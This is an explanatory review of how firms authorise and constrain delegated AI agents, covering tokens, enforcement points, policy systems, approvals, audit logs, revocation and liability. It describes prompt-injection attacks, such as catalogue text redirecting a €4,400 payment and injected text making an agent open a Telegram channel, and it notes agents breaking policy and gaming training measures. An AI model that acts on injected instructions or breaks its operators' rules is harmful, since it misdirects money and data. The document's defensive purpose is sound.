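### A test of delegation under attack

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examine how well agent software limits delegated authority when an attacker fully controls the model's output. They consider four threats:

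- Injected text makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker's purposes (the confused deputy).
- An attacker steals a token and uses it elsewhere.
- Injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions its task doesn't need.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its task requires.

They first built a simple system in which agents pass along one broad token unchanged and the model decides what to allow. All four attacks succeeded, as one would expect from that design. They then assessed three frameworks for building agents, and MCP's authorisation specification, against the threats and eight requirements. The requirements include narrowing authority at each hop, binding tokens to keys, and making authorisation decisions outside the model.

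| Software | How they assessed it | Threats prevented by default | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| MCP, July 2026 | Read the specification | Token theft, in part | One fully, five in part |

MCP fully meets one requirement, short-lived tokens, but it doesn't narrow authority at each hop. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement, and MCP's ratings for key rotation, withdrawal of access and audit differ in a second table in the paper. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the results mostly show how much work they leave to developers.

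Dantuluri and Sundi also wrote an authorisation broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each hop, it issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent's identity and checks every tool call against that token. The program blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. As Dantuluri and Sundi had expected, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

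An experiment measured how much damage a compromised sub-agent could do, using 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A sub-agent with a broad token could reach all 8,100, while one using the authorisation broker could reach exactly the actions its task required, an average of 1.5.

Dantuluri and Sundi used a synthetic environment, and the gap between 8,100 and 1.5 depends on how large they made it and how small they made the tasks. They acknowledge this and put more weight on the finding that the sub-agent's reach doesn't grow with the environment. That property is useful, but it follows from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code works. The experiment didn't use a live model. Each decision took 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is too short to include a network round trip.

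Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the test program, so others can't easily repeat the tests. Their claim to block the confused deputy also needs qualifying, because although the program stops an agent that steps outside its delegated task, a sub-agent with permission to book one delivery can still send the lorry to the wrong place. A single program issues and checks all the tokens, so firms that wanted to use it between them would have to agree on who runs it.

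### Translating one firm's limits into another's

Suppose the freight broker's system offers two scopes, one for requesting quotes and one for bookings up to €500. The manufacturer's limit of €300 matches neither. If the broker's server picks the booking scope, the agent can spend up to €200 more than the manufacturer allowed. If it picks the quote scope, the agent can't book anything.

Structured limits make this easier, but the firms still have to agree on what the numbers mean. At a VAT rate of 20%, a €280 delivery costs €336 including tax, so it falls within a €300 limit only if the limit excludes tax. Two systems can give different answers even when both firms act honestly. An earlier version of Niyikiza's proposal, published through the IETF, defines a common vocabulary for restrictions on tool arguments. The carrier's software can read from a shared format that €300 is a maximum, but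 not what the price includes.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues let each server translate the details it receives, but don't define the format of the result. They ask only that both sides agree on the meaning and apply consistent controls. Until there is a common format, the manufacturer can apply the €300 limit in its own payment tool, where it controls what the limit means. The broker's agent might still make a booking over the limit, but the tool wouldn't pay for it automatically, and the firms would have to settle the matter under their contract.

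### How much of the chain to reveal

The carrier may want to know every agent that handled the booking, so it can refuse requests that came through one it doesn't trust. The freight broker may not want to reveal how many sub-agents it uses or what they do, and the manufacturer may have similar concerns about its own systems.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of disclosure, in which a token shows the whole chain of agents, a selected part of it, or only the current actor. Each level has one version that relies on the authorisation server's account of the chain and another that requires evidence signed by the agents. Signed evidence is harder to fake, but it shows only that an agent took part in the chain, not that its request was sensible.

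Another proposal, which DeCock describes, deals with transaction tokens, which are short-lived internal records of who started a transaction, why, and with what details. Before a request leaves the firm, the firm's authorisation server removes whatever the partner doesn't need and issues a separate statement. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a payment company the customer's transaction limit but not the type of account.

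For a €280 delivery, the carrier should need to see only the current actor, as long as each firm keeps its own record of the rest of the chain. Prasad and colleagues would give the workflow one fixed identifier, which would help the firms match their records in a dispute. If the carrier wants to base its decision on the earlier agents, it has to see them too.

### Where the standards stand

Identity chaining is close to becoming a standard. Version 17 of the draft came out on 19 July 2026, and DeCock reported in August that the IETF's steering group had approved it. That month the draft was waiting to be edited before publication. According to the IETF's approval notice, it has strong support in the working group and many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source login system.

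The work on agents is at a much earlier stage. According to IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the OAuth working group received a new charter in June that explicitly covers agents acting for users. WIMSE, which works on identity for programs, held a meeting on agents the same month. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts, on all subjects, proposed to the OAuth group alone. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so these have no official standing, and they lapse after six months unless renewed.

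Many of these proposals overlap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record who acts for whom across different kinds of token. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a field that lists each delegation; the draft was due to expire on 18 September. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain in the header of a web request, and the receiver checks every link. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) is meant to let any receiver confirm offline that no step in the chain has widened the scope, the amount or the time allowed.

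A firm that has to build something now can safely use token exchange, as well as identity chaining with partners whose software supports it. For limits such as a €300 maximum or a single delivery, it will have to agree on a private format with each partner and expect to replace that format later.

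## Allowing or refusing each call

A €300 limit has no effect unless something compares each booking with it and can stop the booking. An enforcement point, which is a component outside the model, checks each call the model proposes against the rules and allows or refuses it before the tool runs.

### Why the model should not decide

An agent can break rules even when they are in its instructions, so relying on instructions alone is simpler but risky. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an agent in simulated airline customer service, with the airline's policy in its instructions. With no attacker involved, 66.3% of the agent's calls to change something broke the policy, most often because it skipped the confirmation that the policy required from the customer. The agent ran on a fairly small open model, and the strongest models would probably do better, but even a much lower rate would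 be unacceptable in a payment system.

Training can make agents break access rules less often. Surapani and colleagues object that nobody can verify a model's behaviour against every text an attacker might write, and that a model leaves no record of a decision under a stated rule. They add that developers train agents on measurable stand-ins for what they want, and that agents sometimes learn to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. AWS's guidance for its cloud customers, *Secure agent tool usage*, lists relying only on the agent's own reasoning to enforce access rules as a common fault.

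### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose an outside seller has edited the filter supplier's catalogue text to include a notice of new bank details. The purchasing agent reads it and proposes to pay the €4,400 for the filters to that account. The manufacturer has this rule:

```
allow pay_supplier if
    caller  = purchasing agent, acting for purchasing staff
    amount + money already committed <= 5000
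    time    < 18:00 today
    account = account in the vendor record for this supplier
refuse everything else
```

The enforcement point compares the call with the rule and with what the host has recorded about the source of each value:

| Check | This call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Purchasing agent, acting for the employee | Pass |
| Operation | Payment to a supplier | Pass |
| Scope | €4,400 plus €280 for freight, out of €5,000 | Pass |
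| Time | 14:10 | Pass |
| Arguments | Account differs from the vendor record | Fail |
| Provenance | Account number comes from text that outsiders can edit | Fail |

It refuses the payment and returns this message to the model: "Payment refused. The account does not match the vendor record. Use the account on record, or ask purchasing staff to review a change of bank details." The agent can then look up the right account and propose the payment again.

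A scope of "payments up to €5,000" would have allowed the first payment, because it restricts only the operation and the amount, and the call satisfies both. The provenance check depends on the host labelling its data, but the comparison with the vendor record needs only a lookup, so it works even if the host doesn't track sources.

The rule works only if the vendor record is correct. If the agent can also edit the record, injected text can make it change the account number there before paying. The session that pays suppliers should therefore not have permission to edit their details. Better still, the payment tool could accept a supplier number and look up the account itself, so that the model cannot supply a false account number.

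The wording of a refusal can also affect what the agent tries next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses similar rules and refuses any call that no rule allows. By default, its refusal message gives the reason, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's task. This helps after an honest mistake, but after a suspicious payment it could encourage the agent to look for another route, such as emailing a colleague to make the transfer. A safer message names the acceptable corrections.

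### Seven requirements for authorising agents

The payment rule covers one tool in one firm. From their review, Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements for a whole system, which they number R1 to R7:

| Requirement | In the filter purchase | What they find missing |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Attributability | The payment traces back to the employee | A way to rebuild the chain when each firm checks only its own part |
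| R2: Explicit delegation | The grant names the operation, recipient, time and purpose | A standard way to express a task given in plain language |
| R3: Narrowing at each hop | The freight agent gets €300, not €5,000 | A way for the receiver to confirm this across different systems |
| R4: Limits on combined use | Permitted answers must not add up to a secret | Any mechanism that ties cumulative use to the task |
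| R5: Validity in time | Authority ends when the employee cancels the order | Expiry tied to the task instead of the clock |
| R6: Enforcement at the call | Something outside the model can stop the payment | A standard that makes every call pass a check |
| R7: Tamper-resistant records | The firm can show later who allowed the payment | A way to match records between firms |

R4 is the furthest from a solution. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms, from OAuth to isolation, and found that none covers it more than partially. R6 is the other main gap, but several research systems already check each call, so it mostly lacks standardisation and deployment. For R1, R5 and R7, existing mechanisms work fairly well inside one organisation but fail between organisations. When Surapani and colleagues assessed a workflow in which one firm's agent hands a task to another's over A2A,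 they found that none of the seven was covered at all. But they built that example from protocol documents, because they found no documented deployment to assess.

This narrative review draws on 89 sources, which its authors selected from about 180 candidates without claiming to cover the field systematically. Many of the 89 have not been peer reviewed. Two authors assigned the 70 ratings and initially disagreed on nine. A rating of "none" means that they found no such mechanism in their sources, though one may exist elsewhere. The authors don't claim that the seven requirements are complete, and they report no experiment on how many attacks a system that met all seven would stop. The requirements are most useful as a list of questions to ask a supplier or developer.

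### Host, gateway or provider

A firm can check calls in the software that runs the agent, in a gateway between its agents and their tools, or at the tool itself. These places differ in the information available for the check and in how easily a call can bypass it.

| Place | Information available | What can go round it | Who controls it if another firm owns the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's host | The request, the conversation and the source of each value | Programs and sub-agents that call tools directly | The firm that runs the agent |
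| Gateway | Tool, arguments, token and calls by the firm's other agents | Built-in tools and direct connections | The firm that runs the agent, for outgoing calls |
| Provider's server | Token, operation and the provider's own records | Another interface to the same data | The provider |

According to Surapani and colleagues, a check can take more of the task into account when it is closer to the model, but it is harder to bypass when it is closer to the resource. In their example, a mail service that receives no information about the task must either refuse all outside mail or allow a leak.

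A gateway lets a firm apply one policy to many agents. PayPal's stands in front of more than 100 internal MCP servers and handles access control and logging for all of them, according to Saha and colleagues. AWS recommends that a gateway refuse every call that no policy allows, and that it limit the rate of calls. It wants firms to treat the rate limit as a security control, because injected text can trigger hundreds of calls before anyone notices. (AWS sells a gateway that does this.)

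A gateway can apply its rules only to calls that pass through it. Progent can run as a proxy, but Shi and colleagues warn that it then can't protect tools built into the agent. A firm can block some direct calls by keeping the credentials for its tools only in the gateway, so that those calls arrive without a valid token.

A gateway also needs a safe way to fail. When PayPal's search index is unavailable, its gateway lists all its available tools instead, which is sensible for search because the agent can keep working. But an enforcement point should refuse calls it can't check, at least those that spend money or send data out.

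The manufacturer owns the payment tool, so it can check the filter payment in all three places. The host records where the account number came from, the gateway compares that number with the vendor record, and the payment tool checks the token and the total. For the freight booking, the broker makes the last check. The manufacturer can stop its own agent from sending a bad request, but it can't inspect or change the broker's rules. If the broker's agent then calls a carrier, that call doesn't pass through the manufacturer's gateway.

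### What stateless requests leave to implementers

The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, so a gateway or server can no longer check a caller once and treat later calls as part of the same approved conversation. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) describes what people who build gateways and servers are left to handle as a result.

A server has to check every request in full, including whether the token was meant for that server. It also has to tie each long-running task to the identity that started it, because there is no longer a connection that shows whose task it is. Otherwise, someone who learns a task's number might be able to collect its result.

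Kale is most concerned about handles, references such as the basket number a shop's server issues. A handle is ordinary text in the conversation, so injected text can plant an attacker's handle there or get the agent to reveal the user's. Such a handle is a valid credential, as Kale calls it, only if the server's developer has ignored the specification's advice to check the caller's authority every time.

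Limits on totals also take more work to enforce. Any copy of a server or gateway can now process any request, so two payments from the same agent may reach different copies. The copies therefore need a shared total, as did the carriers that dealt with the five sub-agents. However, a large gateway is easier to run because a request no longer has to reach the one copy that holds its session data.

### How well written policies work

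Most experiments on such policies use *AgentDojo* (2024), which provides two basic measures. Attack success is the share of planted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. A policy needs good scores on both, because refusing every call would stop every attack but also keep the agent from doing its ordinary tasks.

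Progent has a model draft a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside text. The model may propose changes as results come in. Ordinary code, a solver for logical formulas, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect at once. Even if injected text leads the model to propose a broader policy, the agent's permissions don't widen without approval.

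NOMOS instead starts from the company's written policy. A model translates the policy into rules once, before the agent goes into service, and the same rules apply to every task. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tests a gateway with a simpler rule, a list of known payees.

| Test on AgentDojo | Attack success, without and with policy | Benign utility, without and with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, tested by Shi and colleagues | 39.9%, 1.0% | 79.4%, 76.3% |
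| Progent on banking tasks, re-run by Yu and colleagues | 46.5%, 5.6% | 79.2%, 62.5% |
| NOMOS on banking tasks, tested by Yu and colleagues | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Known payees on banking tasks, in *aiAuthZ* | 0%, 0% | 100%, 80% |

In the re-run, three quarters of the attacks that got past Progent came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The requests didn't contain the recipient's account number, so a policy drafted from them couldn't specify which account to pay. NOMOS blocked these attacks with a rule similar to the one for the filter payment, which allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in past transactions. The rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent the money to a known payee instead, which the policy allowed.

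Yu and colleagues compared their own system, NOMOS, with a rival on just 16 banking tasks, and the difference in benign utility was not statistically significant. They also reported that NOMOS reduced benign utility by up to 76 percentage points in other AgentDojo settings. The loss was greatest where the agent's ordinary work consists of acting on names and addresses it finds while reading, because a rule against this blocks the work along with the attacks.

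A much simpler policy, used in one of AgentDojo's own defences, limits the agent to tools that a model picks as relevant to the task before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results from published runs and found 6.5% attack success with no loss of benign utility. Rules on arguments and on the order of calls lowered attack success by only a few more percentage points. Shi and colleagues got worse results from the same kind of filter, including a loss of utility. Limiting the tools would still not have stopped the €4,400 payment, because the purchase needs the payment tool.

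The attack rate in *aiAuthZ* reveals little about the policy, because both of the 2026 models it used resisted the attack without help. The gateway did block seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but the test had only 20 attacks for each model and condition. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a better method. It inserts the harmful call directly, as if an attacker fully controlled the model. A company can test its own enforcement point this way without finding an attack that works on the latest model.

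### Rules that a model drafts

A model can draft rules much faster than a person, but many of its drafts don't work. Yu and colleagues' automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. In one case, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools for logging in. Without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked as intended.

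A rule can also pass these checks and still be wrong. For example, one airline rule refused cabin upgrades that the policy allowed. Yu and colleagues therefore replay new rules against recordings of the agent's past work. In a third test domain, the replay exposed a rule that would have refused 47 of 49 calls in runs where the agent had succeeded. A company can test a rule against its own logs in the same way before turning it on.

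With the remaining rules in force, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, partly because the agent made only a third as many changes. Even so, the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, because an improper change usually spoiled the task anyway. For the retailer, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% and task success hardly changed.

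Fixed rules add almost no delay. NOMOS decides in microseconds, excluding network time. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a different design, in which a model reads the conversation before each change, runs took 74% longer on average. Surapani and colleagues expect that a full check of delegation, sources and timing could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. They suggest a quick check for low-risk calls and a full one for the rest. An attacker could then try to overload the system with borderline calls that need the full check.

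### When a person should decide

Strict rules refuse the first payment to a new supplier as well as a payment to a fraudster. In both banking tests, this prevented the agent from completing some legitimate tasks. A person can resolve such cases by phoning the supplier on the number in the vendor record.

Asking a person to approve every call would not work. Surapani and colleagues recommend approval for payments, outside messages, deletions, changes to permissions and new software releases. Suppose the purchasing agent handles 30 orders a day, each with two payments and two emails. It would need 120 approvals a day, nearly all of them routine, which would take 40 minutes at 20 seconds each. Surapani and colleagues expect people who get this many requests to approve them mechanically or to grant a broad "remember my approval". They did not measure this, and they call the right number of requests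 an open research question.

The experiments on policies don't fill that gap, because they assume how the user behaves. In Progent's main test, the simulated user approved every request to widen the policy, and 1.0% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded with a careful reviewer, but Shi and colleagues defined this reviewer as someone who rejects malicious addresses and never allows payments to just anyone, so the 0% shows what perfect attention would achieve. More usefully, only 6% of policy changes needed approval, because the other 94% did not widen the agent's permissions.

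The manufacturer can cut its 120 requests in a similar way. Code can approve a payment if the order matches the contract and the money goes to the account on record. It can also approve a standard email to the address in the contract. People would then decide only about calls that are both hard to undo and unusual, such as a payment to a new account. Drafts, and reservations that lapse by themselves, don't need approval in advance because mistakes in them are easy to correct.

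People may not pay attention even if requests are rare. Someone who sees one a month, and has never seen a bad one, will expect the next to be fine too. They may also have forgotten what the fields mean. Fewer requests give a person more time for each, but the person may not use it.

The design of the request can help, because a bare "Allow this payment?" gives the employee nothing to check. Surapani and colleagues propose showing the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it, and letting the person approve the request once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it. For the filter payment, the screen should show both account numbers and state that the new one came from the catalogue. The firm could also require the employee to enter the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the change by phone, so that a click alone isn't enough to approve the payment.

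Each approval should cover one call with fixed arguments. An employee who approves one payment to a new account has not necessarily approved a second. In the airline figures, the agent's violation rate without enforcement is 66.3% if each change needs its own "yes" from the customer, and 36.8% if one "yes" may cover several announced changes.

These studies include no figures on real reviewers, so a firm should test its own. It can mix test requests with wrong account numbers into the genuine ones and count how many of the test requests reviewers approve. If they approve most of them, the firm should automatically refuse any payment whose account number doesn't match the vendor record until someone has updated the record through a separate process.

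## Records, withdrawal of access and responsibility between organisations

In a freight booking, the manufacturer, the broker and the carrier each check some of the calls and keep their own record of what they allowed. If a lorry goes to the wrong warehouse, somebody has to combine these records to find out which firm made the mistake.

### What a record has to hold

An investigator who wants to reconstruct the booking needs at least these details:

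| Detail | In the freight booking | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The employee who asked for the filters | Manufacturer |
| Operator | The manufacturer for one agent, the broker for the other | Each firm, for its own agent |
| Agent instance | The particular run that made the call, with its model version | The firm that runs the agent |
| Delegation chain | Each agent that passed on authority, and the limits it added | All three firms, in pieces |
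| Tool version | The definition the model read and the program that ran | Caller for the definition, provider for the program |
| Arguments | One lorry, €280, both addresses and the date | Caller and receiver |
| Decision | Allowed or refused, and under which version of which rule | The firm that made the check |
| Result | A booking number or an error, with the time | Caller and receiver |

The record should also show where each argument came from, because an address from the contract looks the same in a log as one from a stranger's email. The host or gateway should write the entry when it handles the call, since a model asked a week later why it chose an address will give a plausible explanation that isn't evidence of what happened.

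Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a similar record that runs from the source data through the decision to the effect of the action. They want one entry for every handoff between agents. In the freight booking, the purchasing agent hands the job to the broker's agent, which hands it to a sub-agent, so the record should have two such entries, plus one for the call to the carrier.

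### Why separate logs don't join

Suppose the three firms' logs contain these entries:

| Firm | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 14:20:03 | Run 8812 requested a delivery for employee 31 |
| Broker | 14:20:09 | Customer M-204 requested a delivery |
| Carrier | 14:19:58 | Broker account 77 booked a lorry |

No identifier appears in more than one log. The carrier's clock is slow, so its booking seems to come before the request. If the manufacturer's agents asked for three deliveries in that minute, an investigator can't tell which request led to this booking. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. Each firm's logs and identity system cover only its own side of the boundary, and they stay separate unless the firms build something to connect them.

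A shared trace identifier solves the matching problem. The manufacturer's host generates a long random number at the start of the purchase and sends it with each request. Every program that handles the work copies the number into its log and passes it on. The investigator can then search all three logs for that number. Trace Context, a web standard, defines a header for carrying the number.

The identifier doesn't show that the entries are true. A program can drop it or attach it to an unrelated request, and a firm can edit its log afterwards. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a log in which any alteration can be detected, and want each firm to sign the record of what its own agents did. They note that a signature proves only that the firm committed itself to that account, not that the action happened.

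A firm can make alterations to its log visible by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry changes every hash after it. The firm could still rewrite the whole log undetected unless it regularly sends the latest hash to its partners.

### What firms keep to themselves

A complete log of the purchase would contain the employee's name, the contract price and perhaps the supplier's emails. Data-protection law limits how much personal data a firm may collect and how long the firm may keep it. The broker also has a commercial reason not to show the manufacturer what it pays the carrier.

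The firms can keep the details private by exchanging only hashes. At the time of the booking, the broker sends the manufacturer a hash of its full entry. If they later disagree, the broker reveals the entry, and the manufacturer checks that it produces the same hash. The broker should add a random number to each entry before computing the hash. Otherwise, someone who knows the rest of the entry could find a price in whole euros below €5,000 by trying fewer than 5,000 values.

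This only works if the broker still has the entry when the dispute starts, so the contract should say how long each firm must keep its records and when it must disclose them.

### Withdrawing access

Suppose the manufacturer issues a token at 14:00 that is valid for an hour and isn't tied to a key. Someone steals it, and the manufacturer cancels it at 14:10. If the carrier checks tokens only locally, by verifying the signature and expiry time, it can't detect the cancellation. The thief can then use the token for another 50 minutes, or for nearly the full hour if the theft and cancellation happen right after 14:00.

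Five-minute tokens would reduce the longest exposure to five minutes, but agents would have to renew them 12 times an hour. For 3,000 agents working at once, that is ten renewals a second. If the server that issues the tokens went down, all the agents would lose access within five minutes.

Alternatively, the carrier can check the token with the issuing server on every call. It then learns of a cancellation immediately, but each call takes longer and fails if the server is unavailable. The issuer can instead notify every firm that may accept the token of a cancellation. This avoids a query for each call, but the issuer needs a list of those firms, and each has to receive the message and act on it.

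The OpenID Foundation completed a standard for such messages, the Shared Signals Framework, in 2025, but it helps only if both firms have adopted it. Kolhe (2026), who leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software, goes too far in arguing in *AI Security* that connected organisations have no standard way to receive these messages.

Even with messages, a partner may keep honouring a grant that the manufacturer has withdrawn:

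- The broker may have exchanged the manufacturer's statement for a token of its own, with a separate expiry time.
- The message may identify the employee by a number that the broker's system doesn't recognise.
- An old API key may still give access to the same service.

The firm's own agent can also act on outdated permissions. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent, which checked its limit only at the beginning, closes a deal above the new one. To prevent this, the enforcement point has to look up the current limit immediately before the agent commits.

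### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of them had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, so Drift's maker, Salesloft, stored tokens that gave access to all these companies' data.

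CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports Salesloft's account of the break-in. The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesloft did not explain how they got into either system.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the attack, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported large numbers of records and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. They used the tokens directly, without tricking the chat agent, so a defence against prompt injection would not have helped.

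The widely repeated figure of over 700 companies comes from CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI agent*, which quotes a Google analyst as saying that Google is aware of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce refers in the same article to a "small number of customers". Kolhe later omitted "potentially", writing that the attackers had inherited access to more than 700 organisations.

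Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The attackers log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | They copy the text of its support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

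Customers had pasted passwords and keys into some of these support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. Its customers learned of the theft 16 days after it happened.

Kolhe uses the case to argue for revocation messages between organisations. Such messages would have made little difference to the Salesforce thefts, because Salesforce could cancel the tokens itself. CyberScoop reports that, according to Google, the attacks stopped once Salesloft and Salesforce had cancelled the tokens. The attackers did the damage in the twelve days before that, when nobody had noticed the thefts.

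Short-lived tokens would not have been enough either, because the export on 17 August took only three minutes and 22 seconds, less than the life of even a five-minute token. Cloudflare recommends giving each integration only the access it needs, accepting its requests only from known network addresses, and watching for unusually large exports.

Withdrawing access took longer for Drift's other connections. Salesloft first said that only customers who used the Salesforce integration were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that on 9 August the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked the tokens for Drift's Google Workspace integration. According to CyberScoop, customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel the keys at each service themselves.

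The attackers deleted the export job to hide what they had done, and Cloudflare had to reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs. Cloudflare adds that records of traffic between two outside services can be difficult to capture. In this case, the requests went to Salesforce with Salesloft's credentials, so they didn't have to pass through any machine Cloudflare ran. Salesloft has since reported better logging, shorter sessions on its internal systems and narrower privileges.

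Some victims had to discover the problem themselves. Elastic, a software company, was not notified but investigated anyway and found that one email account had been exposed. An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

### Who can prevent failures between firms

Reid and colleagues assign controls to whoever can apply them, and who that is changes with the tier of governance. In a shared environment, some controls fall to the members jointly or to the platform that runs the environment.

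| Failure | What the deploying firm can do | What a shared environment can add | What remains in an open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken attribution | Identify its agents and log their actions | A common identity system and a trusted log | Voluntary identity standards |
| Irreversible commitments | Have a person review large ones | Confirmation by both agents and a cooling-off period | Limits on the firm's own exposure |
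| Tools or channels added at run time | Allow only approved connections | Monitored channels for its members' agents | Signed tools and registries that can withdraw them |

An agreement between firms is hard to reverse because the other side acts on it, for example by shipping goods or hiring subcontractors. If both agents restate the terms before they commit, people and monitoring software can spot any mismatch in time to correct it. A cooling-off period gives people time to intervene, but it delays every legitimate order. A one-day wait might be reasonable for a contract worth €50,000, but it would rule out same-day freight.

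An outsider can also add connections to an agent while it is running. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, which used injected text to make an OpenClaw agent open a new Telegram chat connection and take messages from a bot that the attacker controlled. An approved list of connections, enforced outside the model, would prevent this. The host should treat any web address that another party supplies as text and not connect to it.

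Open environments also lack a widely trusted issuer of agent identities. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. This makes reputation scores easy to manipulate, because one operator can create a hundred agents that recommend each other. For websites, Let's Encrypt solved a related problem by issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents, and no organisation with both the standing and the money to create one.

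The paper does not measure how well these controls work. The division of responsibility is the more useful part because it shows a firm which problems its own security team can't solve.

### Who answers for a loss

Good records can show which agent booked the wrong lorry, but they don't determine who pays. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a public registry that ties every agent to a legal person, with legal terms that software checks before each action.

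They also claim that existing law cannot manage these risks, which goes too far, at least for simple cases. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which they cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Their claim is more convincing for chains of agents, where a court may struggle to obtain the evidence.

The deploying firm is usually the first to be held responsible for what its agent does, because the agent isn't a legal person and can't owe money. Under the law of agency in many countries, a human representative who exceeds their instructions can still bind the firm if the firm's own conduct made the other side reasonably believe they had authority. How this applies to software is less settled. If courts apply the same idea, it will matter where the firm states the agent's spending limit. A carrier that received a token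 with a €300 limit could hardly claim it believed a €2,800 booking was authorised. It would have a much better case if the limit appeared only in the agent's private instructions.

**The tool provider** is liable mainly under its contract, which may cap what it has to pay. Suppose the cap is one year's fees and the manufacturer buys one €280 delivery a month from the broker. The broker would then owe at most €3,360, even if a missing lorry stopped production for a day and cost the manufacturer €20,000.

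**The platform** may run the marketplace, the login system or the software in which the agent works. Its responsibility also depends partly on its contract, but people who have no contract with it can bring claims against it too. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed on the basis that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether the company was liable.

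**The model developer** is often the furthest from the loss and may have a contract only with the operator. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The allegations are so far unproven, but the case may clarify what precautions the law expects of developers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so the manufacturer couldn't use it to recover the cost of a lorry.

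Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether deployers should be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. They worry that firms would avoid agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure that risk. But a victim who has to prove carelessness needs logs that the deployer controls.

### Data protection and the EU AI Act

If personal data leaks, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whatever the contract says. Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller then normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator. A controller that first hears of a theft six days after it happened can therefore notify the regulator on the ninth day and still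 meet the deadline.

When several firms are responsible for the same harm, the person affected can claim the full amount from any of them. That firm can then recover the others' shares, but it will need records that show what each firm did.

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that orders filters and books freight would probably not count as one. For systems that do, the Act divides the work along the supply chain:

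- The provider, which puts the system on the market, has to assess its risks and build in automatic logging.
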